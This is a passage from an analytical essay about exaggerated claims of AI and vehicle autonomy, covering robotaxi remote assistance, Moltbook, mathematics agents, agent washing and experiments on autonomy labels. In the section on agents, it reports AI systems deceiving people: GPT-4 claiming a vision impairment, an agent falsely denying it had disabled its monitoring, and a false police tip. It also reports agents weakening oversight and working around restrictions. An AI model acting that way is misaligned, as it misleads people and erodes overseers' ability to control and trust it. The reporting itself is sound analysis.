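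Motional came closest to giving a trend. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6%. The software has probably become better at getting around obstacles, but the percentages don't show whether it needs less help overall. Suppose Motional had 100 interactions in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. With the obstacle share now at 6%, the total would be about 11 if the other 10 had stayed constant, or 1,500 if the 90 had.

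Andrew Miller (2026), who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, wants people to treat remote help as a normal part of automated driving. After the Senate hearing, three people contacted him, seemingly pleased that Waymo had been caught out. Miller has a point, since a company that keeps people available for unusual situations may well be acting responsibly, but the amount of help still affects what the company can claim.

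### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo did publish enough to put an upper limit on the amount of help. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any given time and a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles:

3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 agents ≈ 43 vehicles per agent

70 agents × 60 minutes ÷ 3,000 vehicles = 1.4 minutes of attention per vehicle-hour

The second figure is a maximum if the whole fleet is running, because it assumes that every agent is always busy with one car at a time. If only half the fleet is running, the maximum doubles to 2.8 minutes.

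Using Waymo's weekly totals avoids this uncertainty. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles and give over 400,000 rides a week, so the agents can spend at most about 10.6 seconds per mile, or 1.8 minutes per ride.

These limits are strong evidence that people are not secretly driving the fleet, which would take roughly one person for each moving car. A comment reproduced in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* makes the stronger claim that the staffing figure shows the cars handling the vast majority of situations "without requesting human input". That doesn't follow, because the figure is consistent with both frequent and rare requests. If an agent spends five seconds on each answer, 10.6 seconds of agent time per mile is enough for two answers per mile.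 But the agents might also be idle most of the time, with cars travelling hundreds of miles between answers.

The length of an intervention also doesn't show how critical it was. Waymo's agents do jobs as minor as checking whether a car is clean, which could take as long as the one-word answer in Austin. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent then called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. That probably took much longer than the answer in Austin, but it came after the collision.

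An average also does not show surges in demand. If a street closure causes 200 cars to request help at once, 70 agents cannot answer them all immediately, even if the rest of the week is quiet.

### Rules on remote operators

No federal standard governed remote assistance when Senator Edward J. Markey published his findings on 31 March 2026. His office announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was working on a bill to regulate remote workers' location and qualifications, as well as latency and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

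California has moved faster. On 28 April its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The department's summary says that companies must report data such as system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, but it doesn't mention reporting how many times remote workers help.

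California then passed SB 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version would have required at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis and required assistants, as well as remote drivers, to be in the United States. With 3,000 cars in service, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty, about 14 times as many as it had. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the ratio had no connection to measures such as requests for help per hour, trip or mile. The companies had refused to give Markey those figures.

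By the time SB 1246 reached the governor, its requirement to be in the United States applied to remote drivers, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. A California State Assembly analysis defines remote assistance as excluding remote driving, so the requirement does not appear to cover Waymo's advisers in the Philippines. The bill also requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, according to the CalMatters digest. This addresses surges more directly than a fixed ratio would, but the extra capacity helps little if no one is free to answer. The requirements for remote drivers take effect in 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

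Washington, DC, is also considering a bill that would let its Department of For-Hire Vehicles set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, limit operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence. Rogers (2026) described the bill, which Councilmember Charles Allen revised in November 2026, in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*.

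## Claims about what AI agents did on their own

A report can overstate an AI agent's independence even when no hidden worker does the agent's job. Someone chose the goal, wrote the prompt and gave the agent its accounts and tools. That person may also have fixed a failed step, or run the agent many times and published only the best attempt. People can also pose as agents on public websites.

The phrase "on its own" also has two meanings that reports often don't distinguish. It can mean that the agent finished a task without help, or that it did something nobody had asked for. A freelancer who completes a client's brief alone has worked without help, but the project wasn't the freelancer's idea. The same is true of an agent that works alone toward a goal its user chose.

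Selection is harder to spot, because every published run may be genuine. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts. Over 50 runs, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and whoever ran it could then truthfully report that it completed the task without intervention. Readers would be wrong to expect the next run to succeed, since its chance is still only 5%, and a person would have had to look through the 50 attempts to find the good one.

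### GPT-4 and the hired worker

In March 2023 OpenAI released its GPT-4 model with a safety document describing a test by ARC Evals, a group that evaluated models for dangerous abilities. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* said the model had deceived a real person "in order to get what it wanted done". The person worked through TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Vice also warned that OpenAI had published only an outline of the experiment.

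ARC Evals later published the details in *The TaskRabbit example*. The people who wrote the prompt told GPT-4 to hire someone to open an account with a service that solves captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher carried out its typed commands and described each page in text. The researcher was "fairly forgiving" when a command was ambiguous.

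When a captcha blocked the login to the new account, GPT-4 proposed giving the captcha to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that step with a hint that the hired worker could solve captchas, and GPT-4 went back to the worker. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 generated reasoning about hiding that it was one, and replied that it had a vision impairment. Nobody had scripted this answer, although the prompt had given the model a human name to use. GPT-4 never got into the account because the captcha expired before it could enter the worker's solution, and the researcher ended the test.

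The test is therefore decent evidence that GPT-4 could lie convincingly when the task called for it, but poor evidence that it could hire and manage a worker without help. ARC Evals stepped in to look for abilities just beyond the reach of current models. This was sensible, because a safety tester wants to know if a model needs only one small hint to gain a dangerous ability. In later tests, the group stopped helping agents that got stuck and altered the agents' behaviour only to get past refusals.

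ARC Evals had admitted that a researcher simulated the browser. But the newsletter essay *Modern-day Ghost Stories* points out that this admission was in a note that appeared only when a reader hovered over it, while the main text of the group's web page described the model as navigating to TaskRabbit.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, and it soon had a claimed 1.5 million of them. Posts about machine consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion and the end of humanity spread across other social networks. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the site "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" of recent times. People were impressed by the idea that agents had come up with all this unprompted.

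The security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. The ratio makes the number of agents less impressive, since anyone could register them in bulk, but it isn't evidence that people wrote the posts. If anything, it makes that less likely, because a person with 88 accounts has less time to write for each.

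The evidence about particular posts is stronger. Karpathy shared a post calling for private spaces where humans could not watch the bots. Business Today (2026) reported that MIT Technology Review had found that a person pretending to be a bot wrote it. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher checked the three most viral screenshots about agents communicating in private. Two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

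Owners shaped the real agents too. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of the site, describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, probably with widely varying strictness. The users interviewed for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) mostly chose the material, the direction and the limits, and left individual posts to the agent. Cobus Greyling of the software firm Kore.ai told MIT Technology Review that "nothing happens without explicit human direction" (quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook*, 2026). His claim is too strong if he meant that people directed each post.

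Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how many agents were acting alone. Moltbook's agents normally ran on a schedule, at most once every four hours, so Li reasoned that an agent acting alone would post at regular intervals and that a person's prompting would make the intervals less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours, which have the same average, give just above 1. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. Accounts with fewer than five posts, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

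These percentages are unreliable. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts at random on half of its wake-ups has a coefficient of about 0.71, so Li would not count it as autonomous even though no human had intervened. The "autonomous" accounts also posted a median of 11.3 times a day, when the standard schedule allowed six wake-ups, so some of them may have been simple scripts. Li had no accounts of known type to test the method on and relied mainly on a shutdown in early February, after which every agent needed a new login. But Li reports in one place that the irregular accounts came back first, and in another that the regular ones did.

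Li also traced six viral themes to their earliest posts, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. Three began with accounts that posted irregularly. Li attributed a fourth, the anti-human manifestos, to people, largely because such posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06% after the shutdown, though interest in the joke may also have faded. Another theme, agents' talk of "my human", came from Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Individual fakes are well documented, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much of Moltbook was the agents' own work.

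### The 80–90% estimate

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced that attackers had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) put the AI's share at "80-90% of the campaign", with people needed at perhaps four to six critical decision points per operation.

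In the longer report behind the announcement, Anthropic applied the same percentage to "tactical work". This is a narrower claim, because people chose the targets and authorised the important steps. The company put the human share of "total effort" at 10–20%. The two ranges are shares of different things, even though they add up to 100%. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. Those are reasonable clues, but software makes requests far faster than people do, so an estimate based on them will tend to give a burst of routine queries more weight than an hour of human planning.

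Much of the human work came before the attacks, in building the software framework that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part and that people had done it. Suppose the framework took 300 hours to build, and each target then needed 100 hours of tactical work, of which the AI did 85. The AI's share of the tactical work would be 85% however many targets there were, but its share of all the work would be 21% with one target (85 of 400 hours) and 77% with 30 targets (2,550 of 3,300 hours).

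Klein also said that a person had to review Claude's findings before it moved from one stage to the next, and described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic". These reviews mattered because Claude often overstated its results to the attackers. The share of operations that were fully automated was therefore zero. But Klein thought the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. If one operator could replace ten people, software did about 90% of the work, which fits the published range. Both figures come from Anthropic.

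Anthropic issued one correction, the day after the announcement. It had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The longer report treats the pace as proof that the AI was working autonomously. Several requests per second is still too fast for a person at a keyboard, but ordinary for a conventional script.

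Kevin Beaumont, a cybersecurity researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have hit them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately. Such traces would help confirm that the attack took place, but they wouldn't show how much of it the AI did. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked for evidence that would settle that question, namely how often people had to intervene and which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools. Anthropic has not published a count of interventions beyond its estimate of four to six decision points.

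Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was harsher. He told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack. That accusation is about motive and has no bearing on whether the estimate is accurate. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, shared the doubts about missing detail but thought defenders would be foolish to assume that AI-enabled hacking would stay as limited as it looked.

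### Rating autonomy in mathematics

Mathematicians have kept better records of who did what. They had a practical reason to, since a correct proof doesn't show who or what produced it. The mathematician Terence Tao started a public page that tracks AI's part in solving the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by Paul Erdős. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 of these into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly by finding existing solutions. In at least two cases, a model produced an original proof with little human input.

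Tao also noticed that the more AI had contributed, the simpler the solution tended to be. As The Decoder explains, this is partly a selection effect. Autonomous systems can work through hundreds of obscure problems cheaply, so they find the easy ones that people had neglected. Tao estimated that AI could solve only 1–2% of the open problems with minimal help, but that estimate was for the tools of early 2026 and is now out of date.

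*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a standard way to report mathematical results produced with AI. It is modelled on the SAE levels of driving automation but uses two separate scales. One rates autonomy as primarily human, collaborative or essentially autonomous. The other rates the mathematics from Level 0, negligible novelty, to Level 4, a landmark breakthrough. Under this system, calling a proof "autonomous" doesn't imply that it is important. The paper also proposes "human-AI interaction cards" to document how people and AI worked together, and the team published its prompts and the model's outputs.

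The team tested its research agent, Aletheia, on every Erdős problem then listed as open, and reported the failures too.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checks passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
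| New solutions, complete or partial | 4 |

The other nine of the 13 already had solutions in the literature. A press release could have called the four new solutions autonomous without saying anything false, even though people had to sort through 200 answers to find them. The team thought none of the four was worth a research paper by itself.

Aletheia produced the mathematics for its best result, a paper on quantities called eigenweights, "without any human intervention". People supplied the question, and they also wrote the final text because the mathematicians involved thought that only humans can be accountable for a paper. Feng and colleagues disclose that the result came from a wider set of trials in which Aletheia made no autonomous progress on most problems.

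Choosing between runs raised DeepMind's score on FirstProof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians released in February 2026 to test AI. The DeepMind team ran two versions of Aletheia on the unedited problems. By the majority view of the experts consulted, one version solved four and the other five, but taking the better answer to each problem gives six. OpenAI had a similar score, with five solutions that experts considered correct, according to the DeepMind team. Unlike DeepMind, which had shown what its people did, OpenAI acknowledged human guidance without describing it.

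Other scales define the levels of autonomy differently, so a rating means little without the scale it came from. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in research, the highest level still includes a researcher who periodically inspects the work and changes its direction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) also considers how much knowledge a system starts with. A program that rediscovered mathematics from its foundations would be autonomous in a different sense from one that started with the whole literature.

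### When agents really do act alone

It is now a serious mistake to assume that a human is always secretly doing the work, even after several of these stories have proved false. The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge an agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

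The agents now finish two in five of the projects alone, so the 2025 finding that agents almost never finish such work alone is out of date. A person still chooses each project, as a client would for a human freelancer. The score is therefore evidence that agents can do assigned work without help, but it doesn't measure whether they do things nobody asked for.

Evidence of agents acting on their own comes from incidents that developers have published themselves. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two cases in which agents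 treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might only have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic published a similar account in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Police complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report this. The delay suggests that nobody was watching the agent closely, let alone secretly operating it.

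In all these cases, people set the tasks and gave the agents access to the internet, but they didn't ask for the actions that caused the trouble. Developers have some reasons to exaggerate their agents' independence, because a dangerous agent sounds like a powerful one, and blaming the agent may draw attention away from whoever deployed it. But these disclosures were damaging. Australia's prime minister called the Medicare incident "completely unacceptable", and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A company that wanted to advertise its agents' independence could find less damaging ways to do it.

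Past exaggeration may still lead people to dismiss reports like these, though nobody seems to have measured the effect. The Moltbook post that Karpathy shared was about bots escaping human observation, but a person had written it. Eight months later, OpenAI reported that real agents had weakened its monitoring. Someone who remembers the first story as a hoax could dismiss the second, even though a developer's account of its own systems is much stronger evidence than an anonymous post on a site that anyone could write to.

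### Agent washing

Real progress also makes the word "agent" more valuable to companies with older software to sell. "Agent washing" means relabelling existing products, such as chatbots and scripted automation, as AI agents. Gartner, which had complained about AI washing in 2017, accused vendors of agent washing in a June 2025 press release. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of "agentic AI" vendors were real. The press release didn't include a list of the 130 or Gartner's counting method, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Gartner also sells advice to technology buyers, who need more of it when they distrust vendors.

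Any count of AI agents depends on what qualifies as an agent, and the leading developers don't agree. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and a narrower one from Anthropic, which requires a language model to direct its own process and choice of tools. A fixed script that files expense claims overnight arguably meets OpenAI's definition but clearly fails Anthropic's.

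A company that calls a script an agent overstates its use of AI, but not its autonomy if the script runs by itself. Giving the same label to a chatbot that waits for instructions after every reply does overstate its autonomy, and a buyer may expect it to finish jobs by itself and plan staffing around that. An accusation of agent washing, or misleadingly marketing software as an agent, is easier to assess when it concerns a named product and a specific promise. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI in 2025 after the company had marketed its software as a replacement for human sales and service staff.

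## How autonomy labels change what users expect and do

A label such as "AI-assisted" or "Autopilot" can change what people expect of a product, how they use it, and how they rate it afterwards. Studies often merge these effects, but they can occur separately. Someone may expect a lot from an "AI" product, find it ordinary, and use it as they would have without the label. Changes in use matter most for safety, because expecting too much of a car does harm only if it changes how someone drives.

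To measure a label's effect, researchers have to change a product's description without changing the product, which is much easier with a computer mouse than with a car.

### An ordinary mouse with imaginary AI

Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students use the same office mouse under three descriptions. In one, it was simply a mouse. In another, a pop-up window said that "predictive AI" would correct jerky movements and speed up long ones, and the researchers staged a small set-up error to make this more convincing. In the third, the students rested their left hand on a fake sensor and were told that it let an AI model adjust the cursor to their heart rate and perspiration.

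Before using each version, the students rated how well they expected to do compared with the other versions, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). They then clicked back and forth between pairs of targets, 225 times per version. The researchers scored the clicks using Fitts' law, a standard model of pointing that defines the difficulty of a movement as

difficulty = log₂(2 × distance ÷ target width)

A target 10 pixels wide and 320 pixels away has a difficulty of log₂(64), or 6 bits. Someone who reaches it in 1.2 seconds has a throughput of 5 bits per second. The researchers adjusted the target width for the spread of each person's clicks, so throughput reflects both speed and accuracy.

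| Average result | Plain mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1–7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Workload (0–100, lower is easier) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability (0–100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

The false labels raised expectations by about two points out of seven, and the elaborate story about the sensor raised them no more than the simpler one. Some students may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since the question invited a comparison and they had just heard about the AI. But none of them suspected deception, even when an interviewer asked directly. The researchers found no reliable difference in anything they measured after the students started clicking.

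The experiment could easily have missed a small difference, because von Felten and colleagues chose 28 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized one. For the difference between any two versions, the published averages and test statistics imply a rough 95% margin of error of 0.14 bits per second for throughput, 6 points for workload and 8 points for usability. The throughput result therefore makes it unlikely that either label sped people up by more than about 4%. The usability result is much weaker, because the "predictive AI" label could have raised scores by seven points without the experiment detecting it.

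The biosensor version scored ten points lower than the plain mouse on usability. The differences in usability were significant on one statistical test (p = 0.02) but not on another that suited the unevenly distributed scores better (p = 0.10). Even if the drop was real, the label may not have caused it. The students had to keep one hand on a sensor, and one of them complained about having to concentrate on it.

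The sample was also narrow. The students were 19 to 32, nearly all studied technical subjects, and most were recruited through acquaintances. Their expectations rose a lot, which is surprising because such people should be hard to fool about what a mouse can do. But they had probably used a mouse for most of their lives, which left little room for a false belief to improve their clicking. The result could be different for an unfamiliar device.

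### Rating the product and following its advice

In interviews, students described the "predictive AI" mouse as "smoother" and "faster", although they scored it almost the same as the plain mouse on questionnaires. The apparent effect of a label therefore depends partly on how researchers ask about it.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues ran two online experiments in which people unscrambled words, supposedly with help from an AI that adjusted the difficulty. The supposed AI did nothing. In the first experiment, with 255 people in the analysis, the researchers told one group that the AI responded to their errors, another that it read their stress through a webcam, and a third that they had no help. Only the group told about the error-based AI expected to do significantly better than the group without help and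 rated its own performance higher afterwards. The three groups solved between 68% and 71% of the puzzles, with no significant difference between them.

In the second experiment, 75 people each attempted 40 puzzles with the webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without it, but solved about 24.5 and 24.3. On average, they predicted their score with the fake AI almost exactly but underestimated their score without it. After finishing, they also rated their performance higher with the AI, even though the standard workload questionnaire, which von Felten and colleagues also used, showed no significant difference.

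People who expected more from the webcam AI gained slightly more with it (a correlation of 0.28). Kosch and colleagues treat this as partial support for an effect on performance, but practice could also explain it. People who used the AI second had already done 40 puzzles, so they could reasonably expect to do better.

There is some evidence that a false label can improve performance. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, told people doing a letter-recognition task that an AI would either help or hinder them, although there was no AI. People expected to do well whichever description they heard, and did somewhat better when they thought the AI was present. If this holds for real products, a disclaimer alone may not correct inflated expectations.

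Leffrang and Mueller (2023), in *AI Washing*, tested whether an adviser's label changes how much of its advice people take. They ran two online experiments that rewarded participants for their performance on estimation tasks. Labels on algorithms changed what participants reported thinking of the advisers, but the experiments did not show that these labels changed how much advice participants took. Participants did take more of the same advice when a human adviser had a label suggesting more expertise.

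*Preventing algorithm aversion* reports a counterexample from five experiments with 1,167 participants. People used an algorithm more when it was labeled "learning", including when they were given incentives. Perhaps the label worked because it gave them a specific reason to rely on the algorithm, namely that its predictions would improve. People can infer much less from the label "AI" about what a product will do.

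These experiments all tested claims about using AI or about what it could do, but none tested the claim that a person could stop paying attention, which matters most in a car.

### What drivers infer from a name

Dixon argues in *Autonowashing* that marketing affects how people see a vehicle's automation and later how they use it. The evidence that names affect beliefs is strong. In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 US drivers by telephone (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). Interviewers asked each driver about two randomly chosen names from a list of five for Level 2 systems, without mentioning the brand or describing the system. About 800 people judged each name.

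According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for "Traffic Jam Assist", "Super Cruise", "Driving Assistant Plus" and "ProPilot Assist". Six percent thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. With samples this large, the 15-point gap in views on hands-off driving is very unlikely to be due to chance.

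The names also misled people about what each system allowed, and evidently a name can undersell a system as well as oversell it. Of the five systems, only Super Cruise let drivers keep their hands off the wheel without a warning, yet people were more likely to think this was safe with Autopilot than with Super Cruise.

Tesla objected that the survey did not represent the views of Tesla owners, Digital Trends reported. The objection is correct, and it limits what the survey can show about people who have read the manual and driven the car for a year. But it doesn't matter for people deciding what to buy or borrowing a friend's car, who may know little more than the name.

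IIHS later surveyed about 600 regular users of three partially automated driving systems. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving, although none of these systems makes a vehicle fully self-driving. Regular use had not given all of them an accurate understanding of their systems.

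These differences cannot be attributed to the names. Super Cruise users were the most overconfident, although its name had misled fewer people than "Autopilot" in the telephone survey. Other factors could have affected the answers. Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving and had television commercials in which drivers clapped along to a song. Its owners were also mostly men over 50, while ProPILOT Assist had roughly equal numbers of male and female owners.

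### One car with two names

The best evidence about behaviour comes from Singer and Jenness's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. They recruited 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system, and all of them drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, with its logos hidden. For half the drivers, the system was called "DriveAssist" and the training stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. For the other half, it was called "AutonoDrive" and the training stressed what it could do. Each driver received the training through a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road.

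Both versions contained the same safety information and nothing false, but they presented it differently. The DriveAssist guide had a photograph of a driver with hands resting near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive guide showed a driver smiling with both hands behind her head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded enthusiastic until the section on limitations, then read it quickly in a flat voice.

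After training, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly said that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over, but the groups differed on what the car would do if they didn't. According to AAA (2020), 42% of the AutonoDrive group (about 19 people) thought the system could avoid a car moving into them from the side, compared with 4% of the DriveAssist group (about 2 people). Both groups had been told in training that it could not. AutonoDrive drivers were also more likely to say that the system would make them more comfortable eating at the wheel (65% against 27%) or using a handheld phone (45% against 13%).

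They then drove about 31 miles on a motorway with a researcher beside them. In four two-minute video clips, AutonoDrive drivers had their hands off the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for DriveAssist drivers. Their feet were off the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 54%. Both differences were statistically significant. Since Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, this was a sign of confidence and not necessarily misuse. Singer and Jenness did not report how long drivers looked away from the road, which would have measured inattention more directly.

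Near the end of the outward leg, the system handed control back without advance notice. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's (2020) online summary reports that AutonoDrive drivers were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond. The full report puts the shares at 23% for AutonoDrive and 6% for the other name, or roughly nine drivers and two. But the researchers had chosen four seconds as their cut-off for a late response, and the difference at that cut-off was not significant (p = 0.22). They also told some slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened the longest delays. The experiment therefore does not establish whether the AutonoDrive presentation slowed drivers' reactions.

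How drivers learned about the system affected their behaviour at least as much as its branding did. Those who had watched the car drive itself for a few miles in a demonstration kept their feet off the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 49% for those who had watched a video. The demonstration group was also the least likely to take over within four seconds.

Singer and Jenness changed the name, wording, pictures and tone together, so their experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the name. The telephone survey isolated the name but measured only opinions. Even together, the two studies don't show that renaming a system would by itself change how people drive.

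### Why driving doesn't correct the mistake

Before the drive, AutonoDrive drivers were significantly more confident than DriveAssist drivers in all eight collision scenarios. Afterwards, they were significantly more confident in only three. The gap narrowed because DriveAssist drivers became more confident in five of the eight scenarios, while AutonoDrive drivers' confidence did not change significantly.

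The same thing happened with a question about bends. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly believed that the system would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high rose from 27% before the drive to 62% after it. They had driven smoothly on the motorway for about half an hour, with few chances to discover what the system couldn't do. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, a later journal article on the experiment, reports that most of the differences between the groups persisted after the drive.

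People can learn a system's limits by encountering them. Singer and Jenness describe an earlier experiment in which 51 people used adaptive cruise control on three simulator drives. Those who had read an exaggerated description trusted the system less after each drive, and ended up trusting it less than those who had read an accurate description. A company that oversells its system may therefore lose its customers' trust, and on a real road a customer may discover the system's limits by crashing.

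Drivers also cannot learn from a name what the system is doing at a given moment. In a separate study, IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos of a Mercedes dashboard. Most could not work out what was happening when a vehicle ahead was beyond the car's detection range, and most of those without training struggled to tell when lane centring was inactive. *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, which discusses how Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute explains automation to the public, calls for drivers to have "mode awareness", meaning that they can track and anticipate what an automated system does. A clearer name would help people understand their role before they set off, but they would still need to notice when the car had stopped steering.

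### When customers learn the truth

Customers may also judge a company for misleading them. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (*AI-washing*, 2025) asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company that said it either did or didn't use AI. In the scenario, they later fell ill, the insurer paid less than they had hoped, and they learned whether it had used AI to calculate their cover. Participants then rated the company from 1 (worst) to 7 (best).

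| Average attitude towards the insurer | It used AI | It did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| It had said it used AI | 2.49 | 2.44 |
| It had said it did not | 2.12 | 3.39 |

People rated an insurer much lower when it falsely denied using AI than when it truthfully said it didn't use AI. But when the insurer claimed to use AI, they rated it almost the same whether the claim was true or false. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla infer that consumers have come to expect exaggeration and feel less betrayed by it.

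Another explanation is that people disliked having an AI decide their cover. An insurer that falsely claimed to use AI had lied, but it also hadn't used AI for the calculation, and relief at this may have offset the lie. This explanation fits all four average ratings if the rating starts at 3.39 and drops by 0.29 when the insurer says it uses AI, 0.61 when it really does, and 0.66 when it lies. On this account, people punish both lies equally. This isn't proof, because four numbers can always reproduce four averages, but it does mean that the experiment gives companies little reason to think customers will forgive a false claim to use AI.

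The scenario also differs from most cases of overstated autonomy. Its customers learned that an insurer hadn't used AI. People could react more strongly to learning that a stranger had read their shopping orders, or that a car needed more supervision than its name implied.

### How far the evidence goes

Only one of the three effects, the effect on expectations, is well supported, and mainly for driver assistance. The telephone survey and the AAA Foundation experiment both found large differences in what people thought a system could do, despite using different methods. The mouse and word-puzzle experiments extend this finding to simple software and devices, but they tested labels that claimed AI help rather than independence from people.

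Evidence on whether labels change users' ratings after use is mixed, even for the same kind of task. The AAA Foundation experiment is good evidence that branding and training together change where drivers put their hands and feet, at least on a first drive, but not that a name alone does so or that either causes crashes. Studies of software advice have produced conflicting results. None of these experiments tested whether people check an AI agent's work less carefully when its developer calls it "fully autonomous".

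## False autonomy claims made to investors

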